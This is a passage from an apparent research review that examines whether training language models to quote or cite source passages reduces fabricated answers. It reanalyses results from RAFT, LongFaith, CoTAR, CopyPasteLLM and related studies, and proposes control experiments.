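| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| MARCO (web searches), Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 20.3% | 3.4% |

In the first row, the student trained on wrong facts never copied the right ones in the test, but it still answered 95.2% of questions correctly. Its answers can't have depended on the copied text in the way a reader would assume. The CoTemp result is harder to interpret, because the Qwen student trained on wrong facts still scored 56.9% for selecting the right ones. In the other three rows, training on right facts gave scores three to eight points higher than training on wrong facts, so the content of the evidence sometimes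 matters. All of these figures measure accuracy, not the number of unsupported statements.

Results outside document question answering are similarly mixed. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports that models trained from scratch on reasoning unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that corrupting 70% of the digits in the training examples lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points, but corrupting all of them lowered it to 2.7%.

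Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared training with rationales before and after the answer. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1% after training on answers alone, 67.2% with rationales before the answer and 70.9% with rationales after it. A rationale that follows the answer can't have helped the model reach it during the test, so that gain must have come from training. Shuffling the words in the rationales lowered the score to 34.6% when the rationale came first, but only to 69.6% when the answer came first. A rationale that precedes the answer can evidently affect it, at least for the worse.

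### A simple decomposition

Let s be the chance that the quotations contain the answer, either directly or in combination. Let e₁ be the fabrication rate when they do, and e₀ the rate when they don't. Then

fabrication rate = (1 − s) × e₀ + s × e₁.

These numbers are invented for illustration. If s = 0.9, e₁ = 0.02 and e₀ = 0.5, the rate is 0.05 + 0.018, or 6.8%. If s falls to 0.6, the rate rises to 0.2 + 0.012, or 21.2%.

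In the first case, the 10% of answers with inadequate quotations account for 5 of the 6.8 percentage points. Eliminating every error in answers with adequate quotations would only reduce the fabrication rate to 5%. Teaching the model to refuse when its quotations are inadequate, so that e₀ drops to 0.1, would reduce it to 2.8%. Quoting can also increase fabrication. If the model with the original e₀ fabricated 10% of its answers without quoting, quoting would reduce that rate only if s were above 83%.

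*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made a similar split, based on whether the whole context, rather than the quotation, was sufficient to answer the question. Larger models, such as GPT-4o, did well when the context was sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models often failed even with sufficient context, so e₁ may not be negligible for the small models that developers tend to fine-tune. The leading models also answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. A test that counts only wrong answers would miss these correct but unsupported answers and understate e₀.

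The formula holds whether or not quotations affect the answers. Suppose that 10% of questions are hard, and that on these the model quotes the wrong sentence and fabricates half its answers, while on the rest it fabricates 2%. Inserting the right quotation into every hard case should lower the overall fabrication rate from 6.8% toward 2% if the quotation guides the answer, but leave it at 6.8% if the model already had its answer. Only an experiment that changes the quotations can distinguish these possibilities.

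### Predictions

| Change | If quotations guide the answer | If they only accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace quotations in the training data with paraphrases | More fabrication | No change |
| Train with quotations after the answer | The benefit disappears | The benefit remains |
| Withhold the supporting passage in the test | More refusals | Answers from memory, with irrelevant or invented quotations |
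| Delete the quotation before the model answers | Many answers change | Few answers change |
| Change "Delhi" to "Mumbai" in the quotation | "Mumbai" | "Delhi" |

Removing quotations from the training data shows the effect of quoting only if the reasoning stays. Zhang and colleagues compared RAFT with a version that had no reasoning at all, which can't separate the effect of quoting from that of reasoning. If paraphrases replace the quotations, they should be about as long, because extra text before the answer may itself help. Wadhwa and colleagues found that even meaningless filler before the answer improved GPT-2 somewhat, though less than rationales did.

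**Withholding the supporting passage** sets s close to zero, so the fabrication rate becomes roughly e₀, which depends on what the training examples taught the model to do when the passage is missing. For RAFT, Zhang and colleagues left the supporting passage out of some training examples but kept the same target output, including any quotations from the missing passage, to make the model memorize answers. A RAFT model might therefore fabricate in this test even if it relies on quotations when it has the right passage. Training on examples that end in a refusal should produce a lower e₀.

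Changing the quoted text requires stopping the model after the quotation, editing it and letting the model continue. If the model then answers "Delhi", it could be relying on the original passage, which still says Delhi, or on its memory. Changing the passage as well would distinguish between the two. Deleting the quotation is also worth testing, because Cox and colleagues found that models often didn't need their reasoning but could still be misled by a false version of it.

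## Fine-tuning experiments that measure answer accuracy

### RAFT's scores

Much of the case for training on quoted rationales comes from RAFT. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for five datasets and tested it on questions about the same collections of documents. Two of the datasets are HotpotQA and PubMedQA, which contains yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. For the other three (HuggingFace, Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub), the model must write a working call to machine-learning software, given its documentation.

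One baseline was the untuned chat version of Llama-2-7B, and another was ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers with no documents. Both were tested with and without retrieved documents. GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model, served as a reference.

| Model | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with documents | 71.60 | 41.5 | 29.08 | 60.21 | 65.59 |
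| Untuned, no documents | 56.5 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Untuned, with documents | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.43 | 8.60 | 43.06 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no documents | 59.7 | 6.38 | 61.06 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with documents | 71.6 | 4.41 | 42.59 | 82.80 | 60.29 |
| RAFT | 73.30 | 35.28 | 74.00 | 84.95 | 86.86 |
| RAFT without reasoning | 68.30 | 25.62 | 59.07 | 86.56 | 83.21 |

On HotpotQA, RAFT scored 35.28, far above ordinary fine-tuning with documents (4.41) but below GPT-3.5 (41.5). On PubMedQA, it beat ordinary fine-tuning with documents by only 1.7 points. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, it scored within 0.3 points of a fine-tuned model that had no documents. A model can evidently answer those questions from what it learned in training, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it reads documents well.

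The lowest baselines mostly reflect answer format. An untuned model given the right passages scored 0.03% on HotpotQA, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its scores to a style of answering that doesn't match the reference answers. Jiao and colleagues tested the same chat model on HotpotQA with ten passages and reported an accuracy of 38.2%, which is higher than RAFT's 35.28%. The two studies used different passages and scoring, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the increase from 0.03% to 35.28% clearly overstates how much training improved the model's reading comprehension.

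### What the ablation removed

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the reasoning contributes to RAFT by training a version on bare answers alone. This ablation separates RAFT's gain over ordinary fine-tuning with documents into the gain from training with documents in the context and the further gain from adding the reasoning.

| Step | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
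|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with documents | −3.3 | +21.2 | +16.5 | +3.8 | +22.9 |
| Adding reasoning | +5.0 | +9.7 | +14.9 | −1.6 | +3.7 |

On four of the five datasets, practice at answering from documents raised the score more than the reasoning did. On Torch Hub, the reasoning lowered the score by 1.6 points, though this may be due to chance, since there is only one score per setting.

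Because the ablation removed the quotations along with the reasoning, the second step doesn't isolate the effect of quoting. To explain the gain, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on bare answers quickly overfits, fitting its training examples at the expense of new questions, and that longer targets prevent this. That explanation doesn't depend on quotations. They also note that the answers in the three software datasets already included reasoning, so quoted sentences may account for little of the 14.9-point gain on HuggingFace.

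Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of distractors in training. Models trained on the supporting passage alone often did worse than models trained with distractors as well. The best number of distractors was three for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA, although the main experiments used four. Training with distractors also made models more robust to changes in the number of documents at test time. Adding distractors would work the same way with or without quotations.

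### The Tsinghua replication

In *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison at Tsinghua University. They used the chat version of Llama-2-7B for HotpotQA and PubMedQA, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for DuReader, a set of Chinese search questions. GPT-3.5 wrote the quoted rationales, and each question came with four distractors. The scores below are exact match for HotpotQA and PubMedQA, and F1 for DuReader. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

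| Model, with documents | HotpotQA, no distractors | HotpotQA, with distractors | PubMedQA | DuReader (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 12.07 | 8.72 | 56.42 | 26.06 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.26 | 27.40 | 71.71 | 39.91 |
| RAFT without reasoning | 52.38 | 28.74 | 54.80 | 42.25 |
| RAFT | 54.20 | 39.48 | 74.36 | 57.81 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did much better in this experiment than in the original, so RAFT's lead over it on HotpotQA with distractors shrank from 30.9 points to 12.1. The gain from reasoning was about the same, at 10.7 points compared with 9.7 originally.

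Without distractors (irrelevant passages), reasoning added only 1.8 points on HotpotQA, so it seems to help mainly with selecting evidence. Quoting should also help with this, but paraphrasing the right passage in the rationale might help just as much.

The PubMedQA result is harder to trust. Reasoning appears to add 19.6 points, but the version without it scored 17 points below ordinary fine-tuning and barely above the untuned model with no documents (50.50). Something probably went wrong when the model trained on bare "yes" and "no" answers with documents present, and the gain from reasoning may only reflect avoiding that failure.

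RAFT's score also varied with the type of question. It scored 50.72 on HotpotQA questions that compare two things, and 36.25 on questions like the Mother Love Bone one, where the model must find one fact to look up another. When the PubMedQA task called for a long answer, RAFT's F1 was 14.09, compared with 10.68 for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gain is smaller because long answers depend more on summarizing than on reasoning to a definite result.

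### HIRAG and the choice of practice questions

HIRAG's training data also contains quoted reasoning, with a source number for each quotation. Jiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on this data and compared them with Meta's chat versions of the same models.

| Model | PopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 51.4 | 38.2 | 21.1 | 38.6 |
| HIRAG, Llama-2-7B | 64.9 | 47.2 | 21.8 | 73.7 |
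| Llama-3-8B chat | 62.0 | 41.9 | 18.9 | 63.6 |
| HIRAG, Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | 49.2 | 27.8 | 74.6 |

The largest gain, 35 points on PubMedQA, is partly due to a low baseline. The same Llama-2 chat model scored 58.8 with documents in Zhang and colleagues' test and 56.4 in the Tsinghua test. HIRAG's score of 73.7 is also almost identical to RAFT's 73.3, which Jiao and colleagues took from the RAFT paper.

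Their ablation varied the mix of training questions and kept the total amount of data fixed. Some questions required finding a single fact among irrelevant text, some combining several facts, and some drawing an inference. They tested the models on questions that require information from several documents. Llama-3-8B scored 48% after training only on single-fact questions, 58% after training on equal shares of single-fact and combination questions, and 66% with the best mix of all three types. The chat version scored 56% without any of this training. On the Chinese version of the test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71% untuned, 53% after single-fact training, and 78% with the best mix.

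Every training mix required quotations, but changing the mix alone changed the scores by 18 and 25 points. When the training questions were too simple, both models did worse than their untuned versions. The test is probably small, since every score is a whole number, as it would be with 100 questions. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about crediting a trained model's accuracy to the format of its rationales.

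### Removing the citations but keeping the reasoning

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) came closest to separating the effects of reasoning and evidence in *LongFaith*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model questions from MuSiQue with the verified answers and supporting passages, and had it write one set of rationales with citation markers and another without. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,000 examples of each kind. Two other sets left out different components. The table gives exact-match scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets, including 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-step questions.

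| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted to reason with markers) | 19.0 | 39.2 | 30.4 |
| Reasoning with markers | 40.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Reasoning without markers | 40.2 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Markers, but teacher not told the answer or supporting passages | 30.4 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| Reasoning written from the answer, without passages | 20.0 | 55.8 | 47.4 |

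The markers added 0.4, 3.6 and 1.6 points. With 500 questions per dataset, two equally good models could easily differ by two or three points, so these gains may be due to chance. Most of the improvement over the untuned model remained without the markers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, even a model trained on rationales that the teacher wrote without seeing any passages scored the same as one trained with the full recipe.

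Giving the teacher model the answer and the supporting passages raised scores by ten points on MuSiQue, the source of the training questions, but did not help on the other two datasets. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this difference to answer format. MuSiQue's answers are specific names, so the model trained on the full recipe had learned to give names. When asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, it reasoned that both came from India and answered "India" instead of "yes".

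Format also affects the comparison with the untuned model. In a second version of the experiment, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the rationales and scored the replies in two ways.

| Measure | Model | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Untuned | 19.0 | 39.2 | 30.4 |
| Exact match | Trained | 41.6 | 64.6 | 55.4 |
| Correct answer anywhere in reply | Untuned | 64.2 | 86.2 | 76.6 |
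| Correct answer anywhere in reply | Trained | 62.8 | 85.6 | 80.8 |

Training added 22 to 25 points by exact match. By the looser measure, it added four points on HotpotQA and none on the other two datasets. The looser measure gives rambling replies higher scores, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the true gain is probably between those two estimates.

### Quoted reasoning in newer models

LongFaith used citation markers rather than quotations, so it doesn't show whether copied words would have helped more. In *REFACT*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on reasoning that quotes evidence verbatim between numbered tags. The teacher model was a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1. They report average F1 on five sets of questions about long documents.

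| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| Answers alone | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning with quoted evidence | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| The same, without numbers on the tags | 52.9 | 56.1 |

Quoted reasoning scored 1.9 and 0.7 points higher than bare answers. Removing only the numbers while keeping the quotations lowered scores by 1.2 and 0.9 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that the numbers help the model connect its steps to the evidence. However, differences this small may be mostly noise, in which case the benefit of quoted reasoning is also uncertain.

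On HotpotQA, quoted reasoning raised F1 by 0.8 points for the smaller model and lowered it by 0.3 for the larger. In the Tsinghua study, the equivalent gain for Llama-2-7B was 13.9 points. A likely reason for the difference is that Qwen3 models already reason at length, writing about 1,000 tokens per question before this training. If much of RAFT's gain came from teaching a model to reason before answering, a model that already does so would benefit less.

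Results for another method, CARE, fit this explanation. In *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to include facts from the context in their reasoning, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The average score across four datasets rose from 44.5 to 59.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.8 to 56.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. When Jin and colleagues applied CARE to the two Qwen3 models, the average fell from 53.0 to 52.3 for one and rose from 56.0 to 56.2 for the other. They were testing a competitor to their own method on a slightly different set of tasks, so their results may understate how well CARE can perform.

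### Skipping the quotations at answer time

In *Ext2Gen*, Song, Choi and Kim (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to list the relevant sentences from its context and then answer, with no other reasoning. They used preference optimization on pairs of outputs from eight models, preferring outputs whose answers were closer to the correct one. They then tested the effect of skipping the list. The contexts had up to 25 distractors. GPT-4o judged whether each of 1,000 answers included the correct one.

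| Model | Lists sentences first | Answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 73.3% | 60.2% |
| Trained | 86.0% | 85.0% |

Listing evidence sentences before answering raised the untuned model's accuracy by 13 points, but the trained model's by only one point. Even when the trained model answered directly, it was almost 12 points more accurate than the untuned model that listed sentences first. Skipping the list also cut the trained model's response time from 5.3 seconds to 1.7.

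Practice at finding the extracted sentences may still have helped in training by teaching the model to locate evidence without writing it down, much as GPT-2 benefited from rationales that came after the answer. To test that, Song and colleagues would have needed to train a second model on the same preferences but without the sentences.

Song and colleagues also had a 70-billion-parameter Llama write outputs from only the relevant passages, without distractors, and fine-tuned the smaller model on them. The smaller model scored 68.9%, which is worse than with no training. Fine-tuning it on the best outputs from eight models that were also given the distractors raised the score to 76.3%. Song and colleagues argue that the first set was too ideal to learn from. The teachers differed as well, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a teacher writing quoted rationales should be given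 the same mixture of passages as the student.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments keeps the reasoning and removes only the verbatim quotations. RAFT and its Tsinghua replication remove both, while HIRAG keeps the quotations throughout. LongFaith removes markers, REFACT removes the numbers on its tags, and Ext2Gen removes the extracted sentences only after training.

The comparison would be easy to set up because RAFT's markers already show which words are quotations. A builder could have a model paraphrase the text between the markers at about the same length, keep the rest of each rationale, and train one student on each version. A third student trained on bare answers would show the effect of reasoning. The results for markers suggest that the true difference in accuracy might be two points. Distinguishing a difference of that size from chance would take about 5,000 questions,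 or somewhat fewer if the students are compared question by question. Each student would also need several training runs, since two runs on the same data can produce different results.

### From accuracy to fabrication

If the context always contains the supporting passages, they support every correct answer, so only final answers marked wrong can be fabricated. A gain in accuracy therefore lowers the maximum share of final answers that could be fabricated. In the Tsinghua test on HotpotQA with distractors, adding reasoning reduced this maximum from 71.3% to 60.5%. The actual rates could be far lower, because exact match also rejects refusals and correct answers worded differently from the reference.

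Below that maximum, fabrication can rise along with accuracy. For example, a hypothetical model might answer 60% of questions correctly, decline 30% and fabricate answers to 10% before training, then answer 70% correctly, decline 5% and fabricate answers to 25% afterward. Accuracy would rise by ten points, but fabrication would more than double. Readers could not detect this from the accuracy scores above.

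Training can also change how a model uses evidence without making it more accurate. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned to write reasoning with citations. The share of replies that adopted the correct answer rose in only 7 of 12 configurations, about what chance would produce. But under a 40-word prompt that didn't mention the citation format, the trained models kept their factual grounding scores, while the untrained models' scores fell toward zero. Part of that drop must be due to format, since the untrained models hadn't been told how to cite.

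Accuracy scores also leave out everything before the final answer. A rationale adds claims to the answer, and any of them can be unsupported. The RAFT output that correctly named David Weissman also put Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni in the wrong film. That reply is scored as correct, although a model trained to give only the name would not have made the false statement.

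## Training experiments that count unsupported statements

Three training studies at least partly check what a model writes against the source passages. They train models to gather evidence before giving a cited answer, to answer in copied text, or to add citation markers.

### Quoting, summarizing or pointing before the answer

An older study comes close to the comparison that the accuracy experiments lack, between verbatim quotation and similar reasoning without it. Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *CoTAR*, had models write one of three kinds of reasoning before the answer:

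- Span reasoning lists stretches of text copied from each relevant passage.
- Sentence reasoning states what each passage contributes to the answer.
- Passage reasoning only gives the numbers of the relevant passages.

A fourth version answered directly. The answers also carried citations in one of three forms: copied text labeled with a passage number, a marker after each sentence, or markers for the whole answer. The researchers tested every combination. They prompted GPT-4 with four worked examples and fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model. The questions came from QuoteSum, where people wrote answers by joining copied phrases, and from MS MARCO, a set of web searches.

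One of their measures is a hallucination score from a model that judges whether two texts agree. A higher score is better. The table averages the score over the three forms of citation.

| Model and dataset | No reasoning | Copied spans | Sentences | Passage numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, QuoteSum | 63.7 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| Mistral-7B, QuoteSum | 61.0 | 65.1 | 63.4 | 63.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 62.2 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
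| Flan-T5-XXL, MS MARCO | 63.1 | 60.2 | 63.6 | 62.4 |

Fine-tuned Mistral scored about one to four points higher with every kind of reasoning than with none. Copied spans scored best in one row and worst in another. Each score comes from a single training run, so most of these gaps are small enough to be noise. For Mistral, reasoning before the answer seems to help a little, but copying the evidence word for word has no consistent advantage over summarizing it or just naming the passage.

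Berchansky and colleagues list the score among the measures that compare a model's answer with the human-written one, so it appears to reflect agreement with that answer rather than support from the passages. A true detail that the human left out could lower the score.

Another measure uses a support checker to test whether the cited passages back up the answer. Mistral's results improved on one of the two datasets and worsened on the other when its answers included copied text.

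| Reasoning before the answer | QuoteSum | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 80.6 |
| Copied spans | 74.6 | 93.4 |
| Sentences | 73.6 | 93.4 |
| Passage numbers | 80.1 | 93.7 |

On QuoteSum, span reasoning raised Mistral's hallucination score (higher is better) from 60.9 to 66.0 but lowered its citation score by 12 points, so the training could appear to help or harm depending on which measure is reported. Berchansky and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the datasets to QuoteSum's longer and more complex answers. On MS MARCO, all three kinds of reasoning produced the same gain, so again the copying doesn't explain the improvement.

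GPT-4 quoted more accurately when it listed copied spans before answering. Of the stretches it marked as copied, 90% matched the passage they cited, compared with 81% when it answered directly. The figure fell to 70% when it wrote sentences first, presumably because it then copied from its own summary. But listing spans hardly changed how well its answers agreed with the reference (its hallucination score was 67.6 when it answered directly and 67.0 with spans).

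### Three ways to prompt for copied text

Long and colleagues train a model to copy most of the answer itself from the source passages. They were motivated by a pattern in RAGTruth, whose annotators marked answers from six models. The models that copied more from the passages hallucinated less. Because there were only six models, and they differed in many other ways, this pattern is a reason to run an experiment but doesn't establish that copying reduces hallucination.

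Besides the copy share κ, they use a copy density that gives extra weight to long stretches,

δ = (1/|A|) Σ |f|².

A 20-word answer with copied stretches of six and nine words has δ = (36 + 81)/20 = 5.85. If the same 15 words matched the source only one at a time, δ would fall to 0.75, while κ would stay at 0.75. Density therefore distinguishes quoting the source from using the same words.

They get models to copy in three ways:

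- **CP-Order** has the model extract the relevant sentences and put them in a sensible order, adding nothing.
- **CP-Link** does the same but lets the model write transitions of up to 15 words between the sentences.
- **CP-Refine** has one model write an answer and another review it for copying, relevance and fluency, for up to five rounds.

CP-Refine stops early if an answer's copying score reaches 0.99. The score is 0.6κ, where κ is the fraction of the answer's words that are copied, plus a density term of at most 0.4. An answer therefore needs at least 98% of its words to be copied to reach the target.

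Long and colleagues compared these with two ordinary prompts, one with an instruction to stick to the context and one with an added instruction to include citation markers. They scored the answers with two support checkers. MiniCheck scored each sentence separately, and AlignScore scored each answer as a whole. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B on RAGTruth's questions.

| Prompt | MiniCheck | AlignScore |
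|---|---|---|
| Stick to the context | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| Add citation markers | 74.3 | 77.5 |
| CP-Link | 75.8 | 85.4 |
| CP-Order | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| CP-Refine | 78.1 | 90.9 |

CP-Order beats the prompt for citation markers by 17 points on AlignScore but by only two on MiniCheck. Its MiniCheck score of 76 is oddly low, since its answers contain only sentences copied from the passages and almost all of them should count as supported. If MiniCheck misses that much support in copied text, the answers with markers could be much better supported than their score of 74 suggests. AlignScore may err the other way, since support scores tend to favor copied wording.

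A language model also compared the answers in pairs to produce Elo ratings, with separate ratings for altered details and for false connections between unrelated parts of the text. For Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, CP-Link had the worst rating for false connections on all three datasets. On RAGTruth with Llama, it was 170 points behind CP-Order, so on the usual Elo scale it would win only about 27% of their comparisons. Both methods copy sentences from the passages. The main difference is that CP-Link adds short transitions between them, which can introduce connections that aren't in the source.

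### Copied text with an answer attached

The training uses preference optimization. For each question, DeepSeek-V3 writes six candidate responses: one with each of the three copying methods, one with each of the two ordinary prompts, and one without the passages. Automatic filters screen them for support, copying, relevance and fluency, and a language model then ranks the responses that pass by judging them in a tournament.

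In the next step, which they call answer stamping, Long and colleagues append the correct answer to the best copied response, which becomes the preferred one. They append a wrong answer to each of the other copied responses and leave the ordinary responses unchanged. For training, they pair the preferred response with each of the others, which gives about five pairs per question.

None of these pairs isolates the effect of copying. When both responses are copied, one ends in the correct answer and the other in a wrong one. When one response is ordinary, the preferred response has more copied text but also a correct answer added at the end. The model could learn to copy, to commit to a final answer, to choose the answer in the text, or some mixture of these.

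Long and colleagues call the trained model CopyPasteLLM and emphasize that it needed only 365 training samples, a fiftieth of the 18,000 used for Context-DPO. But each of those samples is a question, and together they yield roughly 1,800 pairs. If each Context-DPO sample is one pair, CopyPasteLLM used about a tenth as many pairs.

The main result is on the part of FaithEval where a fabricated text supports a false answer to a science question. Only one answer option agrees with the text, so any other choice is unsupported.

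| Base model | Best competing method | CopyPasteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.2% (Context-DPO) | 92.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% (Context-DPO) | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% (CoCoLex) | 92.6% |

For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsupported choices fell from 19.8% with Context-DPO to 7.2%. The test had 759 questions, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

But the model can't quote anything in this test, because the prompt requires a single letter with no explanation. The result therefore shows that training on copied text can change which source a model relies on even when it writes no quotation, but not that writing a quotation before the answer helps.

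Long and colleagues also tested the models with step-by-step reasoning, measuring how often the reference answer appeared in the output. Scores were low for every method because FaithEval's answers are long. With Llama-3-8B, CopyPasteLLM scored 37.2% and Context-DPO 36.7%, so its lead shrank from 12.6 points to half a point. With Mistral, CopyPasteLLM kept a substantial lead, 41.8% to 33.8%.

For the trained models, the CopyPasteLLM paper reports only these measures of the answer. It reports results from the support checkers for the prompted responses instead, so it doesn't show how many unsupported statements CopyPasteLLM makes in a full reply.

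### FaithEval in the training data

Of the 365 training questions, 241 come from the same part of FaithEval as the test, 108 from PubMedQA and 16 from RAGTruth. Long and colleagues removed the 241 from the test, so the model wasn't scored on questions it had already seen. But it had still trained on many similar questions, with the text's false answer marked as correct, and Context-DPO had not.

The results on ConFiQA, which Context-DPO was trained on and CopyPasteLLM was not, show how much this matters. These are accuracies for Llama-3-8B.

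| Method | One altered fact | One altered fact in a chain | Every fact in a chain altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to stick to the context | 51.5 | 53.3 | 37.3 |
| ParamMute | 74.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| CopyPasteLLM | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.8 |
| Context-DPO (trained on ConFiQA) | 88.9 | 88.4 | 92.1 |

Each method scores highest on the benchmark it trained on, so some of CopyPasteLLM's lead on FaithEval, perhaps much of it, probably comes from familiarity with that benchmark. But on ConFiQA, which it didn't train on, CopyPasteLLM still does far better than prompting and beats ParamMute, a fine-tuning method that didn't train on ConFiQA either, by five to nine points. With Mistral, it roughly matches Context-DPO, which did train on ConFiQA. The training clearly carries over to new questions.

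### Is it the copying or the answers?

Long and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with two other versions of the method and tested the resulting models on ConFiQA. These versions help separate the effect of copying from that of the stamped answers.

Without the stamped answers, accuracy dropped sharply, often close to that of the untrained model. Part of this drop came from the format, because the test required the final answer in a separate field. On the questions with one altered fact, the model often mentioned the right name in its reasoning but did not give it as the answer. Still, most of the method's accuracy came from the stamped answers, so it is weak evidence for copying.

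The other version left out all three copying methods and built its pairs from ordinary responses. It also did worse than the full method on all three parts of ConFiQA. This is the best evidence in the study that copied text helps, but it isn't conclusive. The procedure attaches wrong answers only to copied responses, so removing those responses may also have removed the pairs that contrast a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers repeated each test with eight random seeds, but the seeds varied only how the models sampled their replies, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

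As with RAFT, paraphrasing the copied text would be a better control, provided the attached answers stayed the same.

Results on PubMedQA suggest that copying helps less when no sentence in the source settles the question. Experts agreed at once on the answers to some of the dataset's questions and had to negotiate the others. With Llama-3-8B, CopyPasteLLM raised accuracy from prompting's 75.5% to 86.9% on the questions where experts agreed at once, but only from 48.9% to 51.3% on the negotiated ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it did slightly worse than prompting on the negotiated questions.

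CoCoLex pushes a model toward the source's words as it generates a reply. With Llama-3-8B, the median copy share of its replies was 99%, compared with 84% for CopyPasteLLM, 63% for Context-DPO and 55% for prompting. Despite copying the most, it produced the reference answer on only 17.9% of FaithEval questions, about half the rate of the other methods.

### Weaker reliance on memory

Long and colleagues also tried to find out what the training changed inside the model. They ran each question with and without the passages. At every step of the model's reasoning with the passages, they looked at the words it assigned the highest probability. They counted a word as knowledge from the context if it occurred in the passages, and as memory if it occurred in the answer the model gave without them. The method skips words that carry little meaning, such as "the", and stops at a word that occurs in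 both the passages and that answer.

CopyPasteLLM gave more weight than the untrained model to words from the context and less to words from memory. It also began using the context earlier in its reply. Plots of the internal activations suggested that the two models represented words from the context in nearly the same way but words from memory differently. The researchers conclude that training mainly lowers the model's confidence in its memory and doesn't make it better at reading.

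This fits the FaithEval result, where the model favors the text's answer without writing any explanation. But the analysis is partly circular, because a model trained to copy will assign higher probability to words from the passages whether or not it relies on them for its answer. The plots also compress thousands of dimensions into two, which can exaggerate or hide differences. A stronger test would be to change the model's activations and check whether the answer changes.

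Long and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a model that uses only words from the passages has fewer opportunities to fabricate, because it has fewer words to choose from. This reasoning applies to a name or number that appears nowhere in the source, but not to source words rearranged into a false claim, as in the advice about 3D ultrasounds.

### Citation markers and a rate of zero

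*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (Pandya, 2026), a study of English and Hindi dialogue, reports the largest reduction. Pandya trained six models to answer from numbered passages and name the passage they used, as in "As noted in passage 1, no, outside beverages are not allowed." The replies contain citation markers but no marked quotations, so the study is only indirect evidence about quoting.

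The training set has 135,000 examples from three collections of English dialogue, some of it machine-translated into Hindi. Training starts with translation between the two languages, moves to English dialogue and then to dialogue in both languages, and ends with a short run of GRPO, which changed almost nothing. The table gives the percentage of replies that the automatic evaluation counted as hallucinated.

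| Model | Before training | After translation | After English dialogue | After dialogue in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base (250M) | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5-Large (780M) | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 1.1 | 1.1 | Empty replies | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 13.5 | 66.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

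Pandya suggests that the marker format discourages fabrication because a model trained on text with a source beside every claim learns that claims need one. LLaMA-3.2-1B is a counterexample. After the English dialogue training, it cited nothing in English, yet its measured fabrication rate in that language was 0.0%. By the end of the dialogue training, it cited a passage in 94% of its Hindi replies, but its measured rate in Hindi was higher, at 3.0%. The two languages differ in other ways that could also affect the rate.

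Pandya's explanation is that LLaMA became noncommittal in English and avoided specific claims. The printed examples don't fit this very well. One reply includes the claim that a 2Pac song was a double A-side and spent two weeks at number one. Another contains a restaurant booking confirmation with the reference number 1ZQDOZ1A, where the expected reply has ENOALFAV. The paper lists the English rate as 0.000, or 0.0% after rounding. The English test has about 4,000 examples, so the evaluation flagged at most two of them.

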